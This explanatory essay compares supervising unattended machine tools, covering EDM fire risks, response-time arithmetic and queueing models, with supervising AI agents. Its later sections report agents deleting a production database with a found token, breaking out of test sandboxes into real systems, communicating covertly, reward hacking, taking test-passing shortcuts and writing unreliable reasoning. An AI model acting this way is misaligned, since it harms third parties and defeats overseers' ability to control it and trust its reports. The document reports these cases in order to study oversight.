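Spark erosion, or electrical discharge machining (EDM), removes metal with electric sparks instead of a cutting edge. The workpiece sits in insulating fluid, often a flammable oil, and an electrode comes close to it without touching. EDM Today's *Protecting Against EDM Fires* (2014) puts the sparks' temperature at 8,000 to 12,000 °C. The oil can't catch fire while the sparks stay well below the surface, because there is no air there. If they reach the surface, they can ignite the vapour above it, and the fire can cripple or destroy the machine in under a minute. The author worked for a company that sells fire suppression systems, but insurers also treat the process as dangerous.

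The process is slow, which makes it tempting to leave a job running overnight. NFU Mutual's *Fire Safety Guide for the Operation of Unattended Machinery*, from a British insurer, says that shops should not do so. Where they can't avoid it, the guide asks for strict management controls, 3 m of clear space around the machine, a fluid with a flash point of about 140 °C, and devices that cover four different conditions:

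- **Fluid level.** A float switch turns the machine off if the level gets too low. The guide recommends at least 40 mm of fluid over the gap where the sparks occur.
- **Temperature.** A thermostat shuts the machine down at least 10 °C below the fluid's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite.
- **Electrode position.** A switch shuts the machine down if the electrode backs away from the work, with a recommended setting of 8 mm. The electrode must never reach the surface.
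- **Arcing.** A device measures the spark frequency and the voltage across the gap, and pulls the electrode back if something bridges the gap.

The guide also suggests considering a further device, independent of the position switch, that shuts the machine down if the electrode rises above its starting point. NFU Mutual wants every primary safety feature on unattended machinery to have a second, independent cut-out, so a stuck float switch doesn't leave the machine unprotected.

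A float switch alone would not be enough even if it never stuck. EDM Today's editor describes a fault in which the normal sparks turn into a continuous arc and a column of material grows upwards from the workpiece. The electrode retreats as the column grows, until the discharges reach the surface of the fluid and ignite the vapour. The fluid level is correct throughout, so the float switch does not trip. The position switch should stop the machine after the first few millimetres of retreat, and the arc detector may act sooner.

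Other advice is stricter in some respects and looser in others. MetalForming (2014), an American trade magazine, says "Don't run machines unattended" and tells shops to test their low-level switches routinely. Arch Insurance's *Toolbox Talk* (2023) accepts that machines often run alone overnight, but allows this only for machines that monitor and correct their own sparks. It also says any machine left running outside working hours should have automatic fire suppression, which NFU Mutual only asks owners to consider. When the suppression system operates, it should shut down the machine and signal an alarm centre, which calls the fire brigade and a keyholder.

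### Detecting a fire and putting it out

When an ordinary machine uses oil as its cutting fluid, fast tools and high-pressure jets fill the enclosure with an oil mist that can catch fire. DGUV's guide reports that the German machine-tool makers' association investigated about 150 such fires between 1987 and 1994. According to the guide, the most frequent causes are tools that overheat or break, so the checks that protect the parts also help prevent fires.

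Prevention can fail, and DGUV's guide therefore sets out what the machine's controls must do when they detect a fire:

1. Stop the axes and drives as quickly as possible.
2. Stop the supply of cutting fluid and any air jets.
3. Keep all doors and covers locked.
4. Shut down the extraction system and close its valve.
5. Release the extinguishing agent, usually carbon dioxide.
6. Set off the visible and audible alarms.

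The machine may also need to close off the area where it loads parts. Most of these steps cut off the fire's supply of oil or air. Closing the extraction valve, which should take less than a second and a half, also keeps flames out of the ducts and stops the fan from sucking out the carbon dioxide. If someone opened the door too early, fresh air could meet hot surfaces and unburnt gas, and flames could burst out.

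DGUV's *Interface machine tool/fire suppression system* (2022) requires higher reliability from the door lock than from the controls that stop the drives, the fluid and the extraction. It also allows the machine to operate only if its doors are locked and its extinguishing system is ready. A scale under the gas cylinder can confirm that enough carbon dioxide is left, so that a shop can't start an overnight run with an empty cylinder.

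Heat sensors react to fire more slowly than optical ones. Oil mist partly blocks ultraviolet light, so infrared sensors suit oily machines better, and both kinds of optical sensor need clean windows. The electronic controls can usually test themselves, but the fire sensors can't, because testing them takes real heat or radiation. DGUV calls for trained staff to do this at least once a year. A sensor inside the enclosure may miss a fire in the chip bin outside, where oily chips left for several days can heat up and ignite by themselves.

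Donohue (2008), in *How It Works*, describes a simpler system in which a plastic tube of pressurised nitrogen runs through the machine. The pressure holds a valve shut on the cylinder of extinguishing agent. A fire bursts the tube, usually within seconds, and the drop in pressure opens the valve. A pressure switch then signals the machine to shut down. In 2008 a system for a medium-sized machine cost about $3,000 to $4,000, according to its maker. Automatic systems like these can generally discharge only once, since carbon dioxide cylinders empty completely, leaving nothing to put out the fire if it starts again.

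DGUV accepts manually triggered extinguishers only where the risk is low and the machine can't run unattended. Machinery Market, a British trade magazine, describes automatic suppression as a legal requirement for machines that run automatically. *Safety Precautions*, from an Okuma machine manual, tells owners to avoid using oil as a cutting fluid. If they have to use it, they need either an operator watching the cutting at all times or an automatic extinguisher. The manual adds "Never attempt untended operation," so having an extinguisher doesn't make it acceptable to leave the machine running unattended.

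### When a stopped machine can wait

A stop is safe if the machine can then be left alone without further harm. A lathe can be left over a weekend if its spindle is at rest, its tool is clear of the work and nothing is burning. An emergency stop does not always make a machine safe to leave. EDM Today warns that some emergency stops on spark-erosion machines turn off the motors and pumps but leave the mains supply connected. After a fire, the machine also has to stay shut down, because restarting it could spray oil onto surfaces that are still hot. DGUV's general rule is that if a safety function fails, the machine should shut down and prevent further operation.

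Safe stops let some shops leave many machines unattended. Donohue described Implant Direct, a Californian maker of dental implants that ran 26 lathes around the clock. A few employees tended them on the second shift, and then everybody went home. Each lathe had a tool monitor and its own fire suppression system. If a lathe stopped overnight, staff read the monitor's log in the morning to find out why. The company would lose some hours of production, but nobody had to reach the lathe in time to prevent something worse.

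CNCCookbook would still prefer to "keep one light on" by leaving one operator in the plant to walk the aisles, listen for bad noises and check on stopped machines. It calls this almost infinitely better than having nobody, but gives no figures. The benefit must depend on how well the shop has prepared. In a shop with few automatic checks, an experienced operator might find a tangle of chips that would otherwise ruin the night's work. The operator would find less in a shop like Implant Direct, and much of the job would be restarting machines.

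Before such a shop closes, its staff do most of what an operator would do during the night. They load the material, prove the program, replace worn tools, and set limits on load, heat and error. Overnight, the machine only compares its measurements with those limits and carries out the responses the staff chose. The shop can leave the machine unattended as long as those responses end in a safe stop.

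## Working out whether the person can act in time

Some faults don't end in a safe stop. A sensor may be missing or stuck, or the harm may continue after the alarm sounds. A nearby person can then help only if they reach the machine before the harm becomes serious, and a shop can work out beforehand whether they can.

### Adding up the response time

The person's response has five parts, and their total has to be shorter than the time the fault allows:

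detection + noticing + travel + diagnosis + action < time until the harm is serious

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a person could perceive a sign of it, such as an alarm. Noticing lasts from then until the person realises something is wrong. They then have to reach the machine, work out what has happened and respond.

Suppose a technician at the far end of a workshop takes 60 seconds to notice an alarm, 90 seconds to walk to the machine, 60 seconds to diagnose the fault and 30 seconds to act. That makes 240 seconds in total, if the alarm sounds as soon as the fault begins. A shop should replace these assumed figures with its own timings.

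Detecting a fault can take longer than all the other steps combined. If there is no alarm and a guard passes the machines once an hour, he will reach a fault 30 minutes after it starts on average, and walking faster would save only seconds. He may also not recognise the fault when he sees it.

The time allowed depends on the harm the shop wants to prevent. Suppose the drill breaks during part 21 of the job with a six-minute cycle. If an alarm sounds at once but the machine keeps cutting, the technician stops it four minutes later, and the shop loses at most two parts. But if a tap enters the undrilled hole 20 seconds after the break, the tap will break too before the technician has noticed the alarm. And if the machine checks the drill only after every tenth part, the alarm may come an hour late.

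An oil fire on a spark-erosion machine allows much less time. It can cripple or destroy the machine in under a minute, and the technician takes that long just to notice the alarm. Even someone beside the machine who noticed immediately would need 90 seconds to diagnose the fire and act. Only automatic suppression is fast enough to save the machine, though a person may still have time to get colleagues out or keep the fire from spreading through the building.

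An AI agent that acts every five seconds completes 48 actions in 240 seconds. If its supervisor doesn't have to walk to the keyboard, the agent still completes 30. Those actions may all be harmless edits to a draft, or the first may be irreversible.

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, wiped both the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent had found an access token stored on the user's machine. Railway's software accepted the request, as it would have from any program with a valid token. A supervisor who needed 30 seconds to respond, let alone four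 minutes, could not have prevented the deletion.

Railway later recovered the data and changed how deletion works. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway's explanation that deletions requested by a program had taken effect immediately, with no way to undo them, while deletions made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Both now have the 48-hour window, which is 720 times as long as the technician's 240 seconds and doesn't require anyone to react faster. Somebody still has to notice the missing data within two days, and the window cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent.

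If stopping is safe whatever the fault is, the person can also save time by stopping the system first and diagnosing it afterwards. The technician then needs 180 seconds instead of 240, and the agent completes 36 actions instead of 48. This works only if people feel free to stop a system that may be working normally, and a false stop at night can be expensive.

### Allowing for delays

A technician who makes the trip in 240 seconds during a rehearsal may take longer at 3 a.m. The American nuclear industry has faced the same problem, because some power plants rely on operators to work valves and switches by hand after a fire. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out how the agency's staff should judge plants' plans for this manual work.

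The guidance distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An operator who succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. A reliable action must have a high success rate with different crews and under somewhat varying conditions. The plant must therefore allow more time than the crew took in a demonstration, to cover problems such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, a faulty radio, smoke along the route, or an operator being on the wrong side of the plant when the fire starts.

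If a locked door adds 60 seconds to the technician's response and a longer walk adds another 120, the response takes 420 seconds, and the AI agent completes 84 actions in that time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers even "tens of minutes, at most" relatively short, and asks for much more rigorous analysis when the time is that short and the actions are complicated. A plan that depends on a person arriving within four minutes has very little room for error.

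The guidance also includes confirming that the action worked, which is not among the five steps above. An operator who closes a valve has to check that the flow has stopped. Someone who presses stop on an AI agent should likewise check that the agent and any jobs it started elsewhere have stopped.

The people the plant relies on for these actions should not also be fighting the fire, running the control room or doing security work at the time. By that standard, a shop could not rely on a night guard on patrol to stop its machines, however close he was.

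Before a nuclear plant relies on an action, at least one established crew, chosen at random, has to demonstrate it within the time available. If the crew fails, the plant can shorten the route, put equipment where it will be needed or assign more people. If none of that works, it has to protect itself some other way, for example with fire barriers and automatic suppression. A machine shop has much less at stake and may reasonably accept a smaller margin. But a trial with a stopwatch takes little effort, and without one the shop can only guess whether the person can act in time.

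### Opening the door on a fire

A nearby person who arrives quickly can make a machine fire worse by opening the door, which lets in air and can cause the fire to reignite violently. DGUV's *Fire on machine tools* (2020), a leaflet from the German accident insurers, describes well-meaning people opening the door to "save" the machine. In its guidance on fire controls, DGUV calls opening the door too early a foreseeable misuse that has been documented in accidents.

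In a 2026 talk on grinding with flammable cutting fluids, *Schleifen mit brennbaren Kühlschmierstoffen*, Sefrin reports 192 notifiable accidents involving fires on metal-cutting machines in Germany between 2015 and 2025. Sefrin works for BGHM, the insurer for the wood and metal trades, and examined the 52 cases in its own files. Of these, 27 were ordinary fires, 22 were flashovers, in which the oil mist ignites all at once, and three were reignitions. One worker opened a machine and a jet of flame burned their face, arms and shoulders. Another was putting out a fire when a second explosion inside the machine burned their face and forearm.

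The files record how the fire was fought in 34 of the 52 cases, and in 22 of those somebody tried to put it out by hand. Fighting the fire may not have caused all 22 injuries, because a flashover could have burned the worker before they picked up an extinguisher. The figures also can't be used to estimate how risky it is to try, because insurers record only accidents that keep someone off work for more than three days. This excludes every fire that a worker put out unharmed and every fire in an empty building. At least one of the injured workers stopped the machine and put out the fire, but breathed in smoke. Sefrin still advises against any risky attempt to fight these fires by hand.

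For anyone near the machine, DGUV gives these instructions:

- When the alarm sounds, leave the danger zone immediately by the escape route and call the fire brigade.
- Never open the machine door during a fire or immediately after it.
- Never touch the machine immediately afterwards. It may be very hot, and burnt cables may have left parts of it live.
- Never restart it immediately.
- Never work at the machine in oil-soaked clothing. Even fire-resistant fabric can catch fire once it has soaked up oil.
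- Never climb inside without first blocking the suppression system, which could release carbon dioxide.

Carbon dioxide is also a danger outside the machine, especially in a small or badly ventilated room. DGUV expects harm to health from a concentration of 5% in the air and danger to life above 8%. After the fire is out, a person who goes back in to look at the damage could suffocate.

People with special training can fight a fire by hand, but only once the cutting fluid, compressed air and extraction are off. The emergency stop can usually shut off all three at once. They can then put the nozzle of an extinguisher or a long lance through a purpose-made hole in the enclosure, keeping the door shut. If the door has to be opened, only the fire service or specially instructed staff may open it. There is no standard waiting time before it is safe, because that depends on the inside of the machine.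 Sefrin advises waiting until the machine has cooled and someone has checked it.

An untrained guard or cleaner's response, then, ends with calling the fire brigade and leaving quickly. To estimate when anyone will fight the fire, the shop still has to add the brigade's travel time. Reaching the machine sooner doesn't help if it puts an untrained person at the door while the inside is still hot.

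### One attendant and several machines

A technician who looks after several machines may not be free to respond, because a second machine may stop while they are still repairing the first. Engineers call this the machine-interference problem, and a standard model of it gives the average time a stopped machine waits for the technician.

One attendant looks after N identical machines and repairs them one at a time, in the order they stopped. Each running machine stops at random at an average rate λ, and the attendant completes repairs at an average rate μ. Running times and repair times are exponentially distributed, so a machine that has run for three hours is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started.

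When k machines are down, the other N − k are running, so new stops occur at the rate (N − k)λ. Over a long period, the number of machines down must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back, which gives (N − k)λPₖ = μPₖ₊₁, where Pₖ is the share of time with k machines down. Applying this repeatedly from k = 0, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, gives the share of time in which every machine is running and the attendant is idle:

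P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − k)!] (λ/μ)ᵏ, summing over k from 0 to N

The attendant is busy for the remaining 1 − P₀ of the time and so completes μ(1 − P₀) repairs an hour. Each machine also goes through a cycle in which it runs for 1/λ on average, waits for W and spends 1/μ under repair, so N machines need N/(1/λ + W + 1/μ) repairs an hour. The two rates must be equal, and solving for the mean wait gives:

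W = N/[μ(1 − P₀)] − 1/λ − 1/μ

Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, derives the same result, except that his version adds the repair time to the wait.

Suppose each machine stops once per four hours of running and a repair takes 20 minutes on average, so λ/μ is 20/240, or 1/12. For four machines, the sum is 1.432 and P₀ is 0.698, so the mean wait is 80/0.3015 − 240 − 20, or about 5.3 minutes. For 12 machines, the sum is 5.036 and P₀ is 0.199, so the mean wait is 240/0.8014 − 240 − 20, or about 39.5 minutes. The table also covers two attendants who can both go to any machine.

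| | 4 machines, 1 attendant | 12 machines, 1 attendant | 12 machines, 2 attendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time each attendant is busy | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| Stops that find no attendant free | 23% | 75% | 24% |
| Mean wait for attention | 5.3 minutes | 39.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Stops that wait more than an hour | 2% | 26% | under 1% |
| Time each machine is running | 90% | 80% | 91% |

The shop would record "one attendant on site" for both of the first two columns. With three times as many machines, the average wait is more than seven times as long, and a quarter of stops go unattended for more than an hour.

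A production manager might still be happy with 12 machines per attendant. Each machine runs 80% of the time instead of 90%, but the shop saves two wages compared with one attendant for every four machines. That may be a sensible choice if stopped machines can wait safely. It's a bad choice if the shop also expects the attendant to catch faults that can't wait, because that person spends most of the night working on another machine.

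Most of the waiting comes from variation in run and repair times. Sztrik gives a formula for the number of machines one attendant could serve with no waiting if every run and repair took exactly its average time. Here that number is 1 + 240/20, or 13, so a manager who planned with averages would conclude that 12 machines leave the attendant with time to spare.

The course notes *Machine-repairmen problem* explain that the result depends on how the repair times vary around their average, but not on how the running times vary. The assumption that machines stop independently may be the least realistic. If a power dip stops all 12 at once and each repair takes 20 minutes, the last machine waits three hours and 40 minutes. The figures describe a long-run average, but a real night starts with every machine running.

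An attendant can do better than first come, first served by leaving a routine repair to deal with something urgent. But they need to know which alarm is urgent, and they may not notice it while their head is inside a lathe. DGUV asks for a fire alarm at least 5 decibels louder than the background noise, but that may not be loud enough if the shop measures the noise at one machine and the attendant is working at a louder one.

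For jobs in which a late response spoils the product, the relevant figure is the share of waits that exceed the time limit, not the average wait. *Calculation of the steady state waiting time distribution*, by Gurevich, Hadad and Keren, extends a related model to such jobs. If a part is ruined after an hour, the attendant with four machines would lose about one in 58 of the parts in stopped machines, and the attendant with 12 would lose about one in four.

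The model also assumes that a machine stays stopped while it waits. An AI agent fits this assumption if it pauses after raising an alert. If the agent instead keeps acting once every five seconds, it will take about 470 more actions during a 39.5-minute wait.

### Remote alarms and on-call staff

A shop can send the alarm to someone off site, as Fabco-Air and Greenwald's shop in Michigan do. That person then diagnoses the problem before travelling, so they don't make a wasted trip and can bring the right spare part.

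Suppose an on-call technician takes five minutes to wake up and read an alert, then 30 minutes to drive in. Those 35 minutes are far too long for a fire or a collision, but slightly shorter than the average wait for an on-site attendant looking after 12 machines. This comparison is fair only if the on-call technician's machines seldom stop. With 12 machines that each stopped every four hours of running, the technician would be called in too often for going home to be worthwhile.

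At Precision Tool in Minnesota, where machines seldom stop, a person waiting on site would have spent nearly every night idle. The evidence for on-call response comes mostly from accounts like this one, in which owners who are pleased with their systems say more about what people do after an alert than about how long they take. A shop can measure its own response time by sending an unannounced test alert at 3 a.m. and timing how long someone takes to arrive.

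The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets plants count off-site staff only if they can arrive in time to perform the required action. Many machine shops would fail that test for a fire, though they would easily pass it for a broken drill on a machine that has stopped itself.

A remote alarm can also fail to reach the person, because their phone is on silent or because the power cut that stopped the machines also took down the shop's internet connection. DGUV lists alerting those responsible as one function of a fire suppression system, but notes that the essential safety requirements of Europe's Machinery Directive don't include it, so a machine could meet those requirements even if its fire alarm sounds only in a hall with nobody there.

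Remote and nearby people can work together. If a specialist at home diagnoses the problem through the camera while a guard walks to the machine, the total time falls from 240 seconds to 180. The guard needs authority to press stop when the specialist asks, and the two need to have practised the call. With software, a remote person can often do the whole job, because they can halt an AI agent from where they are. The agent still keeps acting until the supervisor notices and understands the problem.

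## Finding out which failures of a learned system a person can see

A supervisor can stop a faulty system only after something has revealed the fault. In a workshop, that might be a bang or the smell of hot oil. An AI agent deleting the wrong files makes no noise, and a passer-by would see an ordinary screen. Standing nearby is therefore probably more useful for overseeing a lathe than an agent, though some machining faults are just as hard to notice, and agents leave records that lathes don't.

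### Six differences between a CNC machine and an agent

A CNC machine carries out its stored program line by line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a system that decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. Six differences between the two affect whether a person can spot a fault.

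| | CNC machine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signs of a fault | Often noise, vibration, smoke or a stopped spindle | Rarely any |
| Definition of correct output | A drawing with tolerances | A goal in ordinary language, with gaps |
| Effect of stopping | Usually safe once the tool is clear of the work | Depends on which step the agent has reached |
| Where the harm goes | Mostly to the part, the machine and the building | Wherever the agent's network access and passwords reach |
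| Repetition | Often the same part many times | Often a new task each time |
| Looking right | Nothing has rewarded the machine for appearing correct | Training may have rewarded whatever a checker accepted |

An inspector can check a shaft by measuring whether its diameter is within the limits on the drawing, such as 20 mm give or take 0.02 mm. Even routine office work can lack such a specification, which makes it harder to check. In an example from Anthropic, an agent submits the receipts from a business trip, and the company's software rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The request didn't mention a limit, so the agent has to look it up or ask. Someone checking the finished claim has to know the company's policy as well as the request.

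Several of the other differences depend on the job. An agent halted while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither, but an agent drafting a report can stop at any point. An oil-cooled machine can remain dangerous after it stops. A shop that ships shafts without measuring them can also send bad ones to customers. Some agents process the same kind of invoice thousands of times a day, and some shops cut one large casting and never make another like it.

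The failure in the last row has no real counterpart in conventional machining. Developers train many agents by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts automatically, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. That behaviour can include ways of scoring well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic looked for signs of a related habit in the training of Claude Mythos 5. Late in training, a classifier flagged about 2% of attempts because the model had recognised a rule, written a justification for ignoring it, and broken it. The most common justification, in 42% of all flagged attempts, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

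A wrong setting on a lathe is as likely to affect the dimensions an inspector measures as the ones the inspector skips. But when an agent has been trained to pass a set of checks, its errors may be concentrated in whatever those checks don't cover, so a reviewer who repeats the same checks could find nothing wrong.

### Machining faults that nobody nearby can see

A lathe's controller stores an offset for each tool, which it uses to locate the cutting tip. Suppose the shafts are coming out 0.03 mm too thick. The operator means to take 0.03 mm off the diameter but types the correction with the wrong sign. Every shaft cut after that is 0.06 mm too thick, about the width of a human hair.

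The lathe sounds the same as before, and the chips look the same. The spindle load hardly changes, so a load limit doesn't trip. A machinist with 30 years' experience could stand beside the machine all night without noticing the error, but anyone who can use a micrometer would find it on the first shaft in under a minute.

Measurement can also miss a fault. Steel expands by about 0.012 mm per metre for each degree Celsius. If the machine probes a steel part that is 10 °C too warm and doesn't correct for temperature, a reading of exactly 200 mm means the part will be about 0.024 mm short once it cools. The shop needs a thermometer as well as the probe, or it has to measure the part again after it cools.

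A part can also be bad even when its dimensions are right. A grinding wheel can overheat the surface of a steel shaft, softening it or leaving it prone to cracks, while the diameter stays within tolerance. The damage may be invisible until an inspector etches the surface with acid.

For both kinds of system, the useful question is which instrument reveals each fault, and whether the person has it and uses it. A night guard beside the lathe has no micrometer to measure the parts, while a supervisor beside an agent may have a complete record of its actions but no time to read it.

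### When the tool monitor is itself a learned system

Workshops can have learned systems of their own, such as a monitor that estimates cutting-tool wear from signals like spindle power, vibration and sound. To build one, engineers run a set of tools until they wear out, recording the signals throughout. Every few cuts, they stop and measure the width of the worn strip along the tool's edge under a microscope. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates come close to the measured widths. The engineers then test the model on recordings it didn't train on.

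The monitor's test score depends heavily on which recordings the engineers hold back from training. If they hold back every tenth cut from each tool, the model has already trained on the cuts just before and after, when the tool was almost equally worn, so it can score well without having learned much about other tools. Holding back every recording from some of the tools is a fairer test of how the monitor will do with a new tool. Even that doesn't show how it will do with a different metal, type of cutter or machine.

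A simplified monitor that estimates tool wear from spindle power alone shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in the mild steel used for training, the spindle draws 2.0 kW with a sharp tool and 2.6 kW with a tool at the shop's wear limit of 0.3 mm. The model learns to estimate wear from power within that range.

The shop then switches to a tougher steel that takes 30% more power to cut. A new tool draws 2.6 kW, so the monitor classifies it as worn out and stops the machine. If the shop switches instead to a softer metal that takes 25% less power, a worn-out tool draws 1.95 kW and the monitor classifies it as sharp. The false stop is a nuisance, but somebody finds the idle machine in the morning. In the softer metal, the machine keeps running with a worn-out tool and the screen shows a normal reading.

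Changing the machine can have a similar effect, because a stiffer frame vibrates less and a larger motor draws a different amount of power when turning freely. Real monitors combine several signals, which may make them more robust, but each signal depends on cutting conditions in its own way.

A fixed power limit would also be wrong in the new metal, but the person who set it can see the number and may remember choosing it for mild steel. That person can't see from a model's thousands of internal numbers what conditions it was trained on. Unless the engineers have added a check for unfamiliar signals, the model's estimate for the new metal looks as precise as its estimates for the old one.

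Monitors can also be wrong when none of these things change, as the early alarms in Silva and colleagues' drilling test showed. To check a monitor's accuracy in a new metal, an operator can measure each used tool under a microscope for the first few runs and compare the wear with the monitor's estimate. If the estimate is 0.05 mm and the measured wear is 0.25 mm, the shop knows not to trust the monitor in that metal. It can then train the model on tools worn out in the new metal, or go back to having the machine measure the tool between cuts.

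Tool-wear monitors have an advantage over agents here because engineers train them against microscope measurements that the monitors can't influence. A monitor can still be badly wrong, but training hasn't rewarded it for distorting those measurements.

### Checking an agent's ordinary work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do routine research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast filmed fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed in each condition and then average across the flies.

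One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the results fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Getting the right answer this way takes luck. If five flies move at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mm a second, the average is 8, so an agent that picks the third fly is exactly right and one that picks the first is wrong by half. The task had a stated tolerance, as a part drawing does, and the output met it. As with the overheated shaft, the person checking needed an instrument that showed how the result was made.

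Another of the laboratory's tasks was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward. Python numbers video frames from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering, every label is off by one frame, but the program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

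Ryo's quick check was to plot the positions of the two front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the positions can still alternate when the labels are off by one frame, so the plot would not expose that error. Someone could find it by comparing a few labels with the video.

Reading everything the agent did is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer sooner, though they wouldn't learn whether the agents had used a sound method.

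A more detailed request could rule out some of these shortcuts. The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the method to include, because anyone who spells out every step has already done part of the scientist's job. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed instructions made it generate more text, which cost more.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the system, a usable view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to step in before a failure becomes serious. They observe that agent developers tend to provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval requests, but neglect the knowledge and view an overseer needs to tell when to step in.

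Their cases come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. The laboratory was also unusually likely to find them, because the project's purpose was to examine agents' methods. A scientist who only wanted to know how fast the flies moved might well have accepted the answer.

### Who noticed the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the test in an environment it intended to be sealed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which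 evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, where it found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left them connected.

| Incident | Who noticed | What revealed it | Time from the break-in |
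|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | An AI system that sorts security alerts | About two days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | An alert on 19 July, then matching stolen credentials on 20 July | Nine days |
| Three Claude incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic | A search of 141,006 test records, begun on 23 July | About three months for the earliest |
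| A fourth Claude incident, in January | Anthropic | Records that the first search had missed, found in August | About seven months |

Nobody in the table noticed the problem by watching an agent at work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's alert-sorting system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It knew that automated agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

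OpenAI didn't know either, as Fortune (2026) emphasised. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

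OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages around 26 May and had also seen agents reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to the right test and found that the agents were using a shared software store to pass messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

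On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the software store and it stopped working. This was about as close as the incident came to a failure as visible as smoke from a machine. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store, and they took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

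By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had completed the detection and noticing steps of the response-time sum. It failed at the diagnosis step. The staff had an alert, the right test and the authority to advise a stop, and halting a test would probably have lost little more than some computing time. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in, because agents in later runs found new ways to communicate. But OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

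Anthropic's incidents gave people even less to notice. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the activity. In one incident, a public software registry's security systems removed a malicious package within an hour of publication. That limited the harm, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its records weeks or months later.

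The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant records missed a batch. Anthropic found that batch while assembling records for METR, and the January incident was in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first picked out those with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had a Claude model review the remaining 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

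These tests ran without the safeguards in the companies' released products, so they don't show how often agents break into systems in ordinary use. The delays also cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. The four Claude incidents exclude one from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, which the institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model in that incident had internet access by design.

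### What an agent's written reasoning is worth

Unlike a lathe, many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. At OpenAI, agents wrote openly about how to mislead the program they expected to score them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted to disguise their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

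In one of the experiments that led to the change, Anthropic took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from outside systems during its run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions, and the model had usually described what it saw as part of the simulation.

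In another experiment, Anthropic rewound the run to just before the model committed to a harmful plan and edited the preceding output to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting only because it thought the target was fake, the share acting outside the test environment should have fallen sharply.

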